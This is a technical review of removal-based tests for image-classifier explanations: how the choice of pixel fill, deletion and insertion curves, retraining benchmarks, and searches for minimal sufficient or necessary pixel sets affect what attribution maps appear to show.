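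Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, object to generated fills on more general grounds. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An inpainting model fills the gap with snow to match the surroundings when the snow is removed, and adds more snow when the dog is removed. Snow remains in the image either way, so it looks unimportant. Generated backgrounds are suitable when the classifier relies on the object rather than its surroundings, but the explanation is often meant to find out whether it does.

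### Two curves and their areas

Researchers also use removal to grade attribution maps. The two most popular scores, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018). Petsiuk, Das and Saenko set out the procedure in that paper's supplementary material. The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Record the classifier's score for the chosen class on the whole photograph.
2. Fill in a fixed number of the highest-ranked pixels and record the score again.
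3. Repeat with the next pixels in the ranking until only fill is left.
4. Plot the scores against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

A low area under the deletion curve is good, because removing the most important pixels should lower the score early. Insertion starts from an image that is all fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) uses the usual fills, which are zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. Other papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), call the deletion test "pixel flipping".

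Suppose the score is 0.9 for the whole photograph and falls to 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 as four equal groups of pixels disappear. The area under each segment is its width, 0.25, times the average of the scores at its two ends:

0.25 × (0.75 + 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.075) = 0.369, or about 0.37

A better map might lower the score to 0.1 in the first step and to 0.05 in the second, where it stays. Its area would be 0.17.

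*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) links deletion to necessity and insertion to sufficiency. Strictly, this holds only for single points on the curves. At a threshold of 0.5, the top quarter of the pixels in the first example is not necessary, since the score is still 0.6 without it, but the top half is, since removing it lowers the score to 0.3. The area under a curve averages over sets of every size, so it measures the quality of the whole ranking and doesn't show whether a particular set is necessary or sufficient.

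The best ranking can also differ between the two scores. In the earlier example with a ship, water and a harbour, the order ship, harbour, water has the highest insertion area, at 0.56, but the order harbour, ship, water has the lowest deletion area, at 0.49. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest insertion area also gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. The ship example doesn't meet this condition. The best single unit is the ship, with a score of 0.45, but the best pair is water and harbour, with 0.81, so no ranking can give both.

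Both scores are still in regular use. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps that maximize insertion area, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports insertion minus deletion to measure faithfulness, or how well a map reflects what the classifier does. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) interprets both scores more cautiously. A high insertion area shows only that the restored pixels are enough to produce the class along one path of altered images. The fill, the masking method and the step size determine that path, and the network may reach the same output by a different internal computation.

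### How much the fill changes the ranking

If a change of fill shifted every map's score by the same amount, one could still use the scores to choose between maps. Picard and colleagues tested whether it does. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, the large labelled collection behind the usual 1,000 categories. They repeated the calculation with different fills, and their full comparison used 11:

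- four single colours: black, a random colour, and the dataset's mean and median colours
- the photograph's own mean colour
- two kinds of random noise
- the photograph's pixels, shuffled either locally or across the whole image
- two versions that scrambled the photograph's spatial frequencies

The ranking of the methods under deletion changed greatly with the fill, so someone could pick a fill that helped a favoured method win. The ranking under insertion was much more stable. In a further experiment with a vision transformer, nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unreliable as before and insertion was somewhat less stable than on the ResNet.

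The stability of insertion is less reassuring than it sounds. Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data, using its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They found that 80% of the insertion area accumulated mostly on strongly out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion area accumulated mostly on images still close to the training data. The worked example above shows why deletion behaves this way, since the first two of its four steps contribute 81% of the area. The researchers seem to have chosen the 80% cut-off themselves, so the important finding is the contrast between the two curves.

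Their explanation is that insertion begins with an image of pure fill and gives a high score to any map that quickly brings the network back to images like those it was trained on. This would make the ranking similar for every fill even if it were wrong. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) had already preferred deletion for a related reason. The first images in deletion are close to the photograph, while insertion starts from a black image that is far from it.

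Picard and colleagues show that the dependence on the fill arises even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Filling pixel i with zero lowers the score by x_i·w_i, so the best deletion order starts with the largest x_i·w_i. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order.

Their second result is for a fill that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel. This changes the score by w_i/2 on average, whatever the pixel's original value, so the best order depends only on the weights. For example, a dim pixel might have value 0.2 and weight 2, and a bright one value 0.9 and weight 1. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score more for the bright pixel (0.9 against 0.4), but adding noise changes it more for the dim one (1 against 0.5 on average).

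Picard and colleagues conclude that two other methods, saliency and SmoothGrad, are optimal for this fill because they rank pixels by weight from highest to lowest. This order appears to be backwards. Adding noise between 0 and 1 raises a pixel's value on average, which raises the score if the pixel's weight is positive, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest deletion area. Their order would be optimal if the noise lowered pixel values on average. The main point still holds, since the best ranking is by x_i·w_i for one fill and by weight alone for the other. In the linear model, unlike in the ship example, the best order for deletion is also the best for insertion with the same fill.

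One proposed remedy was to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area. Picard and colleagues tested this difference with 10 fills and 12 attribution methods and found that the ranking of the methods still depended on the fill. They suggest that earlier results were more favourable because the fills used removed little information.

### Removing information without making the image strange

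Picard and colleagues want a fill to remove the information in a region while keeping the altered image close to the network's training images. They measured removal by how far the network's raw class scores fell as the fill spread, and closeness by the distance in those scores to the nearest training image. Among the existing fills, those that removed more information also made the images less like the training images. A ResNet-50 shown nothing but fill still confidently predicted a class for most of the fills they tried, so a fill that looks empty to a person may still carry information for the network.

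Their own proposal is to compute a separate fill for each network. One can describe any image as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase, which fixes the position of its crests. The method sets the strengths r to typical values for the dataset and searches for the phases φ that minimise

‖f(image with strengths r and phases φ)‖²

where f is the output of the network's second-to-last layer. If the search succeeds completely, this output is zero, and the class scores come only from constants in the last layer. The resulting images look quite different for different networks. According to Picard and colleagues, this fill removes more information than the existing ones while keeping images closer to the training data.

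This is the most principled of the fixed fills, though some of its advantage comes from how it is chosen, because the search directly minimises internal activity and both measures depend on the network's own responses. The search also optimises an image made entirely of fill, whereas a removal test mixes fill with pieces of a photograph, and that mixture may not be neutral. The search requires access to the network's internals, and Picard and colleagues acknowledge that it may not find the best solution.

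### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues coined the term "missingness bias" for changes in the output caused by the way a unit is removed. When they blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most predictions had little to do with the picture.

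The bias made LIME's explanations of this network almost useless. When the researchers ran LIME with eight fill colours, the top-ranked regions agreed across colours little more than randomly chosen regions would. They also removed the top-ranked regions to see how quickly the label changed. On this test, LIME's explanation of the network did no better than a random ranking, or than an explanation of a differently trained copy or of a vision transformer.

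Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a similar failure on a brain scan. The classifier answers "tumour" for the full scan, but "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. They measure the bias over a whole dataset by comparing how often the classifier predicts each class before and after the removals. If p_c is the share of untouched images that get class c, and q_c the share of masked images that do, then

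missingness bias = sum over all classes c of q_c × ln(q_c / p_c)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the classifier labels half of the untouched scans "tumour" but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19. The bias is zero when the shares don't change, which can happen even if many individual answers change, as long as the changes cancel out. Some of the shift may be legitimate, since a scan whose tumour is covered contains no evidence of a tumour.

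### Retraining and noisy fills

The best-known early remedy was to train a new network on images that already contain the fill. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this procedure as remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered training set, and measures its accuracy on the altered test set. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method. The paper argues that without retraining, one can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was removed or because the images became unlike those the network was trained on. The procedure required a lot of computation, since it trained five networks for each attribution method at each level of removal.

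ROAR also measured the behaviour of a retrained network rather than that of the original classifier. The new network can use evidence that the old one ignored, and accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information is gone. The outline of the removed area could also reveal the class. If a method always removes pixels in the shape of a bird, the new network can learn to recognise birds by the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how researchers identified this problem and how a later benchmark, ROAD, tried to fix it. ROAD, from *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), estimates each missing pixel from its surroundings and adds a little noise, so that it is harder to tell which pixels are original. Its results agreed with those from retraining closely enough that the paper dropped the retraining step.

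*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that both benchmarks favour blurry maps. Blurring a map can't add information about the classifier, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The shape of the removed area probably explains much of this. On photographs of 200 bird species, the retrained network had an accuracy of 71% after half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% after one random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither choice used any information about the classifier, but the rectangle would have scored far better as an explanation.

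Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, kept the network and the fill but gave less weight to altered images that looked less like any known class. They multiplied each output by a number between 0 and 1 that measured this resemblance, with the original photograph at 1 and a fully grey image at 0. This reduces the influence of confident answers on meaningless images, but it also reduces the influence of images that no longer resemble any class because the removal took away real evidence.

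### Dropping tokens and correcting the output

A vision transformer doesn't need a fill, because it can process a sequence of any length. It turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and the tokens for removed patches can be left out. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer with tokens left out kept a roughly even spread of predicted classes, and that its wrong answers were usually still related to the picture. LIME's explanation of this network now clearly beat the explanations of other networks and the random one. They also found that retraining with half the patches missing helped the ResNet a great deal but made little difference to the transformer.

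Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for shortcuts by dropping tokens. Their network divides a photograph into 196 tokens. They drop one token at a time and record the fall in confidence for the correct class, then compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box with those outside it. Some of the most influential tokens covered watermarks.

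They also compared their method with a test that adds noise to the object or to its surroundings. For 20 to 41% of the 4,375 photographs, depending on the network and the measure, the two tests disagreed about whether the classifier relied more on the surroundings. The method of removal therefore matters, but this comparison can't show which test is right. The main evidence that token dropping is cleaner still comes from the experiments by Jain and colleagues. Dropping one token at a time can also miss evidence that appears in several patches, because the network can still use the other patches. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the network could in principle still detect the outline of what is missing.

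Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its output. Their method, MCal, takes the list z of raw class scores for a masked image and computes Wz + b, where W is a table of numbers and b is a list of numbers. MCal chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction for the masked image matches the prediction for the unmasked one. Every local optimum of this problem is also a global one, so standard training methods converge to the best solution. Training took five seconds or less in the reported runs. The researchers recommend a separate correction for each share of the image removed, such as 10% or 20%.

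They tested MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays and images of breast tissue, and on medical text and tables. It often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, and more than adapting a transformer to ignore masked patches. Much of the advantage over retraining seems to come from using a separate correction for each removal level, because a single correction for all levels typically did worse. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also preserved the original confidence better after the correction.

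MCal has not been shown to work for a classifier with 1,000 classes. The full correction would require fitting 1,001,000 numbers, and the researchers warn of overfitting when there are many classes. MCal is also better suited to tests of sufficiency than to tests of necessity, because it learns to reproduce the original answer whatever the mask covers. Even when the mask hides the whole tumour, training pushes the answer towards "tumour". In both kinds of test, the explanation describes the corrected classifier, not the original one.

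### What a report of a removal test must state

No current fill is neutral for every classifier, so a removal result means little without a description of the removal. A reader needs the following to judge or repeat the test:

- The units and the step size. A curve that removes 1% of the pixels at a time follows a different path from one that removes whole superpixels.
- The exact fill, such as the colour value, the strength of the blur or the name of the inpainting model, and whether insertion and deletion used the same one. If the mask was wider than the unit, the report should give the extra width.
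- The output measured, whether probability or raw score, and its value on the untouched photograph and on an image of pure fill. A confident prediction on pure fill is a warning.
- The result with at least one fill of a different kind. If two maps swap places, the test hasn't shown which is better.
- The result of removing random regions of the same size and shape. Scattered pixels are a poor comparison for a map that highlights a compact blob.
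- Any retraining, correction or change to the network, since the explanation then applies to the altered version.
- For a generated fill, examples of the altered images, so that readers can check whether the content is gone and whether something new has appeared.

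## Finding the smallest sufficient set of pixels, and what it shows

A photograph contains too many possible sets of pixels to test them all, so practical searches test a single sequence of sets and keep the best one. Some start from the whole picture and remove pixels, while others rank the pixels and then add them in order to a blank image.

### Removing pixels one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, introduced sufficient input subsets. These are small sets of pixels, words or other inputs that keep a classifier's confidence above a threshold when a fill replaces everything else. Their fill is each pixel's average value over the dataset, because zeros affected the predictions more. The search, called backward selection, works as follows:

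1. Fill in each visible pixel in turn, record the confidence without it, and restore it.
2. Permanently fill the pixel whose loss lowered the confidence least.
3. Repeat until no pixels are left, and note the order in which they went.
4. Starting from the empty image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

The search continues after the confidence first drops below the threshold, because the confidence can rise again as more pixels are removed. It returns the smallest sufficient set on its path. Removing any single pixel from this set would bring the confidence below the threshold, but smaller sufficient sets may exist off the path. In the earlier example of a ship, water and a harbour, with a threshold of 0.4, the search removes the ship first because that lowers the confidence least. It therefore returns water and harbour, although the ship alone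 would have met the threshold.

To find more sets, the procedure fills in the first one and searches the remaining pixels, repeating until they no longer reach the threshold. In the example, the second pass finds the ship. Sets found this way never share a pixel, so at a threshold of 0.5 the search would find the pair water and harbour but miss the other two sufficient pairs.

Backward selection needs about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a 32 by 32 picture, and about 4 billion for the 299 by 299 pixels that the network Inception v3 takes. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, therefore replaced the first step with a gradient. One backward pass through the network estimates how fading each pixel slightly would change the confidence. Their version fills the 100 pixels that seem least useful, computes a new gradient, and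 repeats this about 900 times per image. A batch of 32 images took one to two minutes on ten graphics processors. Fading a pixel slightly can affect the confidence differently from removing it, so the estimates can be wrong and the final set may be larger than necessary. The set is still always sufficient, because the last step tests it on the network.

### Ranking the pixels first

The tool ReX, which Chockler and colleagues developed, needs only the classifier's output and no gradients. It builds its ranking from rectangles:

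1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles, and run the classifier on every combination of visible and filled rectangles.
2. Give each rectangle a responsibility of 1/m, where m is the number of rectangles in the smallest minimal sufficient combination that contains it. A rectangle that is enough alone gets 1, two that work only together get 1/2 each, and one that belongs to no such combination gets 0.
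3. Take the smallest combination that keeps the label and cut its rectangles into four again, one rectangle at a time, while the others in the combination stay visible. Stop when the pieces have fewer than 10 pixels or all four have the same responsibility.
4. Spread each piece's responsibility evenly over its pixels, and average the results from 20 random starting cuts.
5. Add the pixels to a fully filled image, highest first, until the original label returns.

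The published pseudocode counts rectangles slightly differently in the second step, but the paper's definition and worked examples follow the rule given here. The number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one starting cut gave a crude map, and further cuts revealed a peak on either side of the person. The rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to label the image "bus". A second sufficient set of pixels, around the front tyre, also needed a sliver of the rear one.

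ReX assumes that the most important pixels lie inside the most important rectangles. Chockler and colleagues say this can fail in principle but that they don't see it fail in practice. The method favours compact sets, though, because if a classifier depended on pixels scattered over all four rectangles, every rectangle would get the same score and ReX would move on to another cut.

The ranking greatly affects the size of the set. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, ReX's sets covered 3.3% of the image on average. When the researchers applied the same final step to LIME's ranking, the average was 6.5%, and with one version of SHAP it was 67%. The classifier returns the original label for all of these sets, so a set's size is at best an upper limit on the minimum number of pixels the classifier needs.

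### Confident answers from a few dots

In the 2020 study, Carter and colleagues applied backward selection to three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. At a confidence threshold of 0.99, the average sufficient set covered 2.2 to 2.5% of the image, or about 25 pixels. These sets look like meaningless dots to a person, and the researchers coined the term "overinterpretation" for a classifier's high confidence in a class based on such pixels.

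They then kept exactly 5% of each image, the last 51 or so pixels left in the search. The networks' average confidence was slightly higher on these pixels alone than on the whole images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the original networks and then for new networks trained only on the kept pixels.

| Network | Original, whole images | Original, selected 5% | Original, random 5% | Retrained, selected 5% | Retrained, random 5% |
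|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG-16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people classified 100 of the reduced images, which came from earlier versions of the three networks. They were right 19.2% of the time when shown 5% of the pixels, 40.0% with 30% and 68.2% with 50%. Guessing would give 10%, and people score about 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images. Four participants is a very small sample, but the gap at 5% is so large that a bigger sample would hardly close it.

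On ImageNet, the researchers used the gradient version with Inception v3 and a threshold of 0.9. The sets covered 9.1% of the image on average, from 1.1% for the class "bearskin" to 40% for "English foxhound". Many lay largely outside the object. The set for a pizza followed the plate and the table, the set for a giant panda included bamboo, and the set for a traffic light consisted of sky. Across 1,000 images, the selected pixels were concentrated along the borders, which the researchers took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

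Their own checks make the border result less convincing. On CIFAR-10, the gradient version also produced sets concentrated near the edges, but the slower search mostly did not. The slower search did put many of ResNet-20's pixels along the bottom edge because of how it broke ties. When the researchers broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. Each set is sufficient wherever it lies, but its location depends on the search as well as the network.

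### What the retraining result shows

Carter and colleagues retrained networks to check that the results didn't come only from the filled images looking strange, which is much the same reason the ROAR benchmark uses retraining. The CIFAR-10 networks lost almost no accuracy. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the original network on whole images.

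However, networks trained on a random 10% of ImageNet pixels reached 64.5% accuracy. The right class was among the network's top five predictions 85.4% of the time with random pixels and 83.7% with selected ones. Vandenhirtz and Vogt (2025), in *From Pixels to Perception*, similarly found that a network trained on an evenly spaced grid of 20% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images reached 94.6%, compared with 95.8% for one trained on whole images. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network can learn to do without most of them. High accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a search has found anything special.

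The CIFAR-10 result at 5% looks stronger, with selected pixels beating random ones by about 40 percentage points, but the pattern of visible pixels may encode the original network's answer. The pixels were chosen to preserve that network's prediction, in the test images as well as the training images. Vandenhirtz and Vogt describe this problem for methods that learn to select pixels.

Carter and colleagues also trained networks on pixels that a different network had chosen. Each network's accuracy closely matched that of the network that chose the pixels, rather than its own accuracy on whole images, which fits this suspicion. A ResNet-20 trained on whole images is 92.5% accurate, but it reached 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that a ResNet-18 had chosen. That is almost exactly the ResNet-18's own accuracy, and a VGG-16 trained on those pixels reached it too. A ResNet-18 trained on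 the ResNet-20's pixels reached only 92.5%.

The researchers concluded that the pixels carry a valid signal regardless of architecture. It seems at least as likely that the new networks learned to infer the old network's answer from which pixels it selected. The pixels may also contain real evidence about the class, but this experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Networks trained only on whole images were poor at classifying one another's selected pixels. One ResNet-18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet-18, which differed only in its random starting point, reached 25.8% on the same pixels, a ResNet-20 reached 29.2% and a VGG-16 reached 27.5%. Carter and colleagues infer that the training images don't determine which of many patterns a network learns. A pixel set therefore explains one particular trained network, and someone who retrains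 the same design on the same data needs a new explanation.

### Fifteen networks on the same photographs

Kelly and colleagues used ReX to compare three networks from each of five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, half of them with known labels. They used the same settings and random seed throughout. EVA is a vision transformer design that scales to about a billion parameters.

| Family | Average set, % of image | Accuracy, % |
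|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1 | 88.0–89.4 |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0 | 89.0–89.4 |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6 | 87.2–90.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4 | 82.8–84.2 |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0 | 80.0–84.0 |

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones. They also suggest that small sets show how well a network copes with heavily filled images. The second interpretation fits the table better, since the families with the smallest sets are among the most accurate. But accuracy on ImageNet can't rule out overfitting, because a shortcut that works throughout the dataset would raise accuracy too.

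The sizes also depend on the search. ReX's sets for Inception v3 averaged 23.9% of the image. The gradient search of Carter and colleagues found sets averaging 9.1% for the same design, even though their sets had to produce a confidence of at least 0.9 and ReX's had to produce only the right label. The comparison is rough because the images and the trained versions differed, and Carter and colleagues included only confidently classified images. Still, it suggests that ReX's sets for this design are well above the minimum size. A different search or fill might change the ranking of the families.

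The sets also lay in different places. The researchers measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. The average between the best networks of each family ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Part of the low overlap comes from the difference in size, because a set covering 5.4% of an image and a set covering 23% have a coefficient of only 0.38 even when the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. ReX also returned only its top-ranked set for each network, so low overlap doesn't prove that one network ignores the region another one uses. Both networks may be able to use either region but rank them differently.

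Single cases are sometimes more informative. The best networks all labelled a grey fox "hyena", and none of their sets included the black-striped tail, which a person would use to tell a grey fox from a hyena. For a picture of a home cinema, a ConvNeXt and an EVA network gave different labels, "television" and "home theater", but their sets were similar in size and position, so the location of the pixels didn't explain the disagreement.

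For all 15 networks, the average set was larger when the network was wrong. After allowing for differences in accuracy, the increase was 2.6 percentage points of the image area. Kelly and colleagues propose checking set size after each classification as a warning of possible error. But on CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found that misclassified images had smaller sets at every threshold. Their method required high confidence and ReX doesn't, which may explain the difference. Anyone who wants to use set size as a warning would have to check whether errors have larger or smaller sets with their own network and search method.

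These sets remain in use: *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adopts the same definition for medical images.

### Are pixels a neutral choice?

The main argument for pixels is that using them doesn't build human expectations into the explanation. Carter and colleagues argue that if a network relies on nonsensical patterns, a faithful method should show them, and that a method that favours sensible-looking regions could mislead people into trusting the network.

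In earlier work on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carter and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a simpler network that has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's sets mostly formed short connected strokes, while the simpler network's pixels were spread over the whole digit. An explanation built from strokes could have hidden this difference. The result also shows that pixel sets can be readable, since the search found strokes even though it didn't require pixels to be kept together.

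Although pixels are a neutral unit, the search method can still favour some sets of pixels over others. ReX favours compact regions, the gradient search favoured edges on CIFAR-10, and even a tie-breaking rule changed which pixels were selected. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) make their preference explicit in *EXP-CAM*. For each image, they train a small network to produce a mask that preserves the classifier's label, confidence and internal activity. The training penalises large or ragged masks, because penalising size alone often leaves isolated specks.

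They report that 1 to 2% of the pixels in an MNIST digit, or about 8 to 16 of 784, are enough to preserve both the label and the confidence. This result is best taken as an illustration, because they show example digits but don't say how many they tested or how often the method failed. Most of an MNIST image is also plain background, so removing it loses little information.

Vandenhirtz and Vogt object that people see things as made of parts, so an explanation for people should keep or remove whole regions. The test with four participants supports their point about readability. It doesn't show that the pixel sets describe the network inaccurately, and Kelly and colleagues say they are studying networks rather than trying to help users. For a developer who suspects a shortcut, an unreadable set can be a useful warning. Vandenhirtz and Vogt judged their regions by example pictures and by overlap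 with object outlines, and didn't test whether readers understood them better.

### A few pixels on a blank image

The more serious objection is that the network's training included no such images. Kelly and colleagues accept that virtually every image ReX tests is out-of-distribution, but they think that if the network still classifies these images sensibly, this shows it can handle them.

The CIFAR-10 results rule out the simplest form of the objection, that a nearly blank image produces the right answer by itself. The original networks performed at chance on random 5% subsets, so the choice of pixels matters. But a search that tries hundreds of thousands of altered images and keeps those with the highest confidence may find patterns that work only against that fill. The poor transfer between networks would be expected if many of the patterns were of this kind, though it would also occur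 if each network had learned different real cues.

Carter and colleagues distinguish their sets from adversarial examples, which are images altered specifically to fool a network, because the visible pixels keep their original values. But the search selects and overwrites the other 95% of the image. Original pixels on a fill can also produce a wrong class, as with the ladybug classified as an "adolescent newt".

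Some evidence suggests that small sufficient sets matter in practice. When Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels missing, the sets grew, and accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images rose by 5 to 6 percentage points. Averaging several networks also gave larger sets and higher accuracy. These results fit the idea that networks with tiny sufficient sets rely on fragile patterns. But training with missing pixels could make a network more robust for other reasons, so the larger sets may be only a side effect.

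A sufficient pixel set therefore shows that a pattern can trigger the label when the other pixels are replaced with a given fill, which is weaker than showing that the network relied on that pattern in the whole photograph. A useful control would be to run the same search for a class the network did not predict. Carter and colleagues searched only for the predicted class. If 5% of the pixels in a ship photograph could also yield "frog" at 99% confidence, the dots that yield "ship" would be weak evidence of why the network recognised the ship.

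## Why hiding pixels is a weak test of necessity

A few pixels on a blank background may be enough for a classifier to assign a label, even if it doesn't need them in the full photograph. To test whether it needs them, one can hide only those pixels and see whether the label changes. The altered image still looks much like a photograph, which is an advantage over the test of sufficiency. But photographs contain a lot of duplicated evidence, so hiding a few pixels often doesn't change the label. When the label does change, the reason may have little to do with what the pixels showed.

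### When almost any part will do

Suppose an object covers 10,000 pixels and the classifier recognises it from any 500 of them. No single pixel is necessary, since hiding it leaves 9,999 others. The label changes only when fewer than 500 pixels are left, so a minimal necessary set contains 9,501 pixels. In general, if any k of n units are enough, a minimal sufficient set has k units and a minimal necessary set has n − k + 1.

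Hiding any 9,501 of the object's pixels is enough to change the result, and the number of ways to choose them has 860 digits. A tool that prints one of these sets tells the user only that nearly the whole object must be hidden. Deletion curves don't help either. If the score depends only on whether 500 pixels remain, it stays flat while the first 95% of the object's pixels are removed, whatever the order. This fits Chockler and colleagues' view that a low area under the deletion curve reflects the quality of the model on certain types of images, not the quality of an explanation.

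If we divide the same object into five parts, any two of which are enough for the label, a minimal necessary set has four parts. This set still covers most of the object, so larger units don't remove the redundancy. But there are only five such sets, and a person can understand the rule that the label stays the same as long as at least two parts are visible.

Wang and colleagues use a tiny model to show how redundancy can mislead a comparison of rankings. The model takes three inputs, ignores the third and outputs the larger of the first two. When all three inputs are 1, setting either of the first two to 0 leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary by itself, although each is sufficient. One attribution method ranks the inputs third, second, first, and another ranks them first, third, second. Deleting inputs in either order leaves the output at 1 for two steps and then drops it to 0.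 The two rankings therefore get the same deletion score, even though the first puts the irrelevant input on top. Their insertion scores differ, because adding inputs back restores the output after two steps in the first order but after one in the second.

The necessity test gives the right answer about the imagined classifier, which doesn't need any particular pixel. But the classifier may still have used a pixel it didn't need.

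### Giving redundant units a share

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply it to an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote passes the test, because changing one vote still leaves a 10–1 victory. But if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive.

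Their definition of a cause allows such imagined changes, called contingencies. Roughly, a vote is a cause if it is decisive under some contingency, and its degree of responsibility is

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that make it decisive. Each voter in the 11–0 election has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1, and in a 1001–0 election it is 1/501.

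The same rule gives every pixel in the example above a share of responsibility. A pixel becomes decisive once 9,500 others are hidden, so its responsibility is 1/9,501. Each of the five parts becomes decisive once three others are hidden, so its responsibility is 1/4. The but-for test gives zero in both cases. The shares are not probabilities and don't have to sum to one. For the five parts, they sum to 5/4. In practice, 1/9,501 would be hard to tell from zero, because a real classifier's scores vary by more than that.

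The tool ReX computes a different kind of responsibility, which Chockler and colleagues call "sufficient responsibility", so its maps should not be read as maps of necessity. This measure depends on the size of the smallest sufficient set, so it would be 1/500 for each pixel and 1/2 for each part. It can change in the opposite direction from the contingency rule. In the earlier example of a kitchen where either of two lamps gives enough light to read by, each lamp gets 1 from ReX's measure and 1/2 from the contingency rule. If reading takes both lamps, each gets 1/2 from ReX's measure and 1 from the contingency rule.

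A unit's share of responsibility also depends on how the units are grouped. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers a version of the election in which one voter controls eight of the eleven votes and another controls three. The first voter has a responsibility of 1. The second has a responsibility of 1/2, because those three votes would decide the election if the first voter split the other eight 4–4.

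An image unit can't be split in this way, because each unit is either kept or hidden whole. Suppose eleven pixels are divided into a region of eight and a region of three, and any six visible pixels are enough for the classifier to give the label. Hiding the small region never changes the label, whether or not the large one is visible, so the small region's responsibility is zero. If each pixel were its own unit, each pixel in the small region would have a responsibility of 1/6. Merging pixels can therefore reduce a contribution to zero, as well as make one easier to see.

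### When any change counts

These examples assume that hiding a pixel means overwriting it with a fixed fill. In a contrastive explanation, pixels count as necessary if some new values for them change the label. This makes necessity too easy to establish, because even a pixel unrelated to the object can count as necessary if changing it to a particular colour changes the label.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, set out the formal link with adversarial examples. They measure the distance between two inputs by the number of features that differ, here the number of altered pixels. A photograph then has a contrastive set of k pixels, possibly with some superfluous ones, exactly when it has an adversarial example within distance k. The proof is short:

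1. If some change to the k pixels alters the label, the changed photograph is an adversarial example within distance k.
2. If an adversarial example exists, the pixels in which it differs from the photograph form a contrastive set, because changing only those pixels altered the label.

Izza and Marques-Silva state the result for a particular set of pixels, which is slightly too strong. An adversarial example that alters three pixels in one corner doesn't make three pixels in another corner contrastive. Their proof does support the version about the number of pixels, so finding the smallest contrastive explanation is the same task as fooling the network by altering the fewest pixels.

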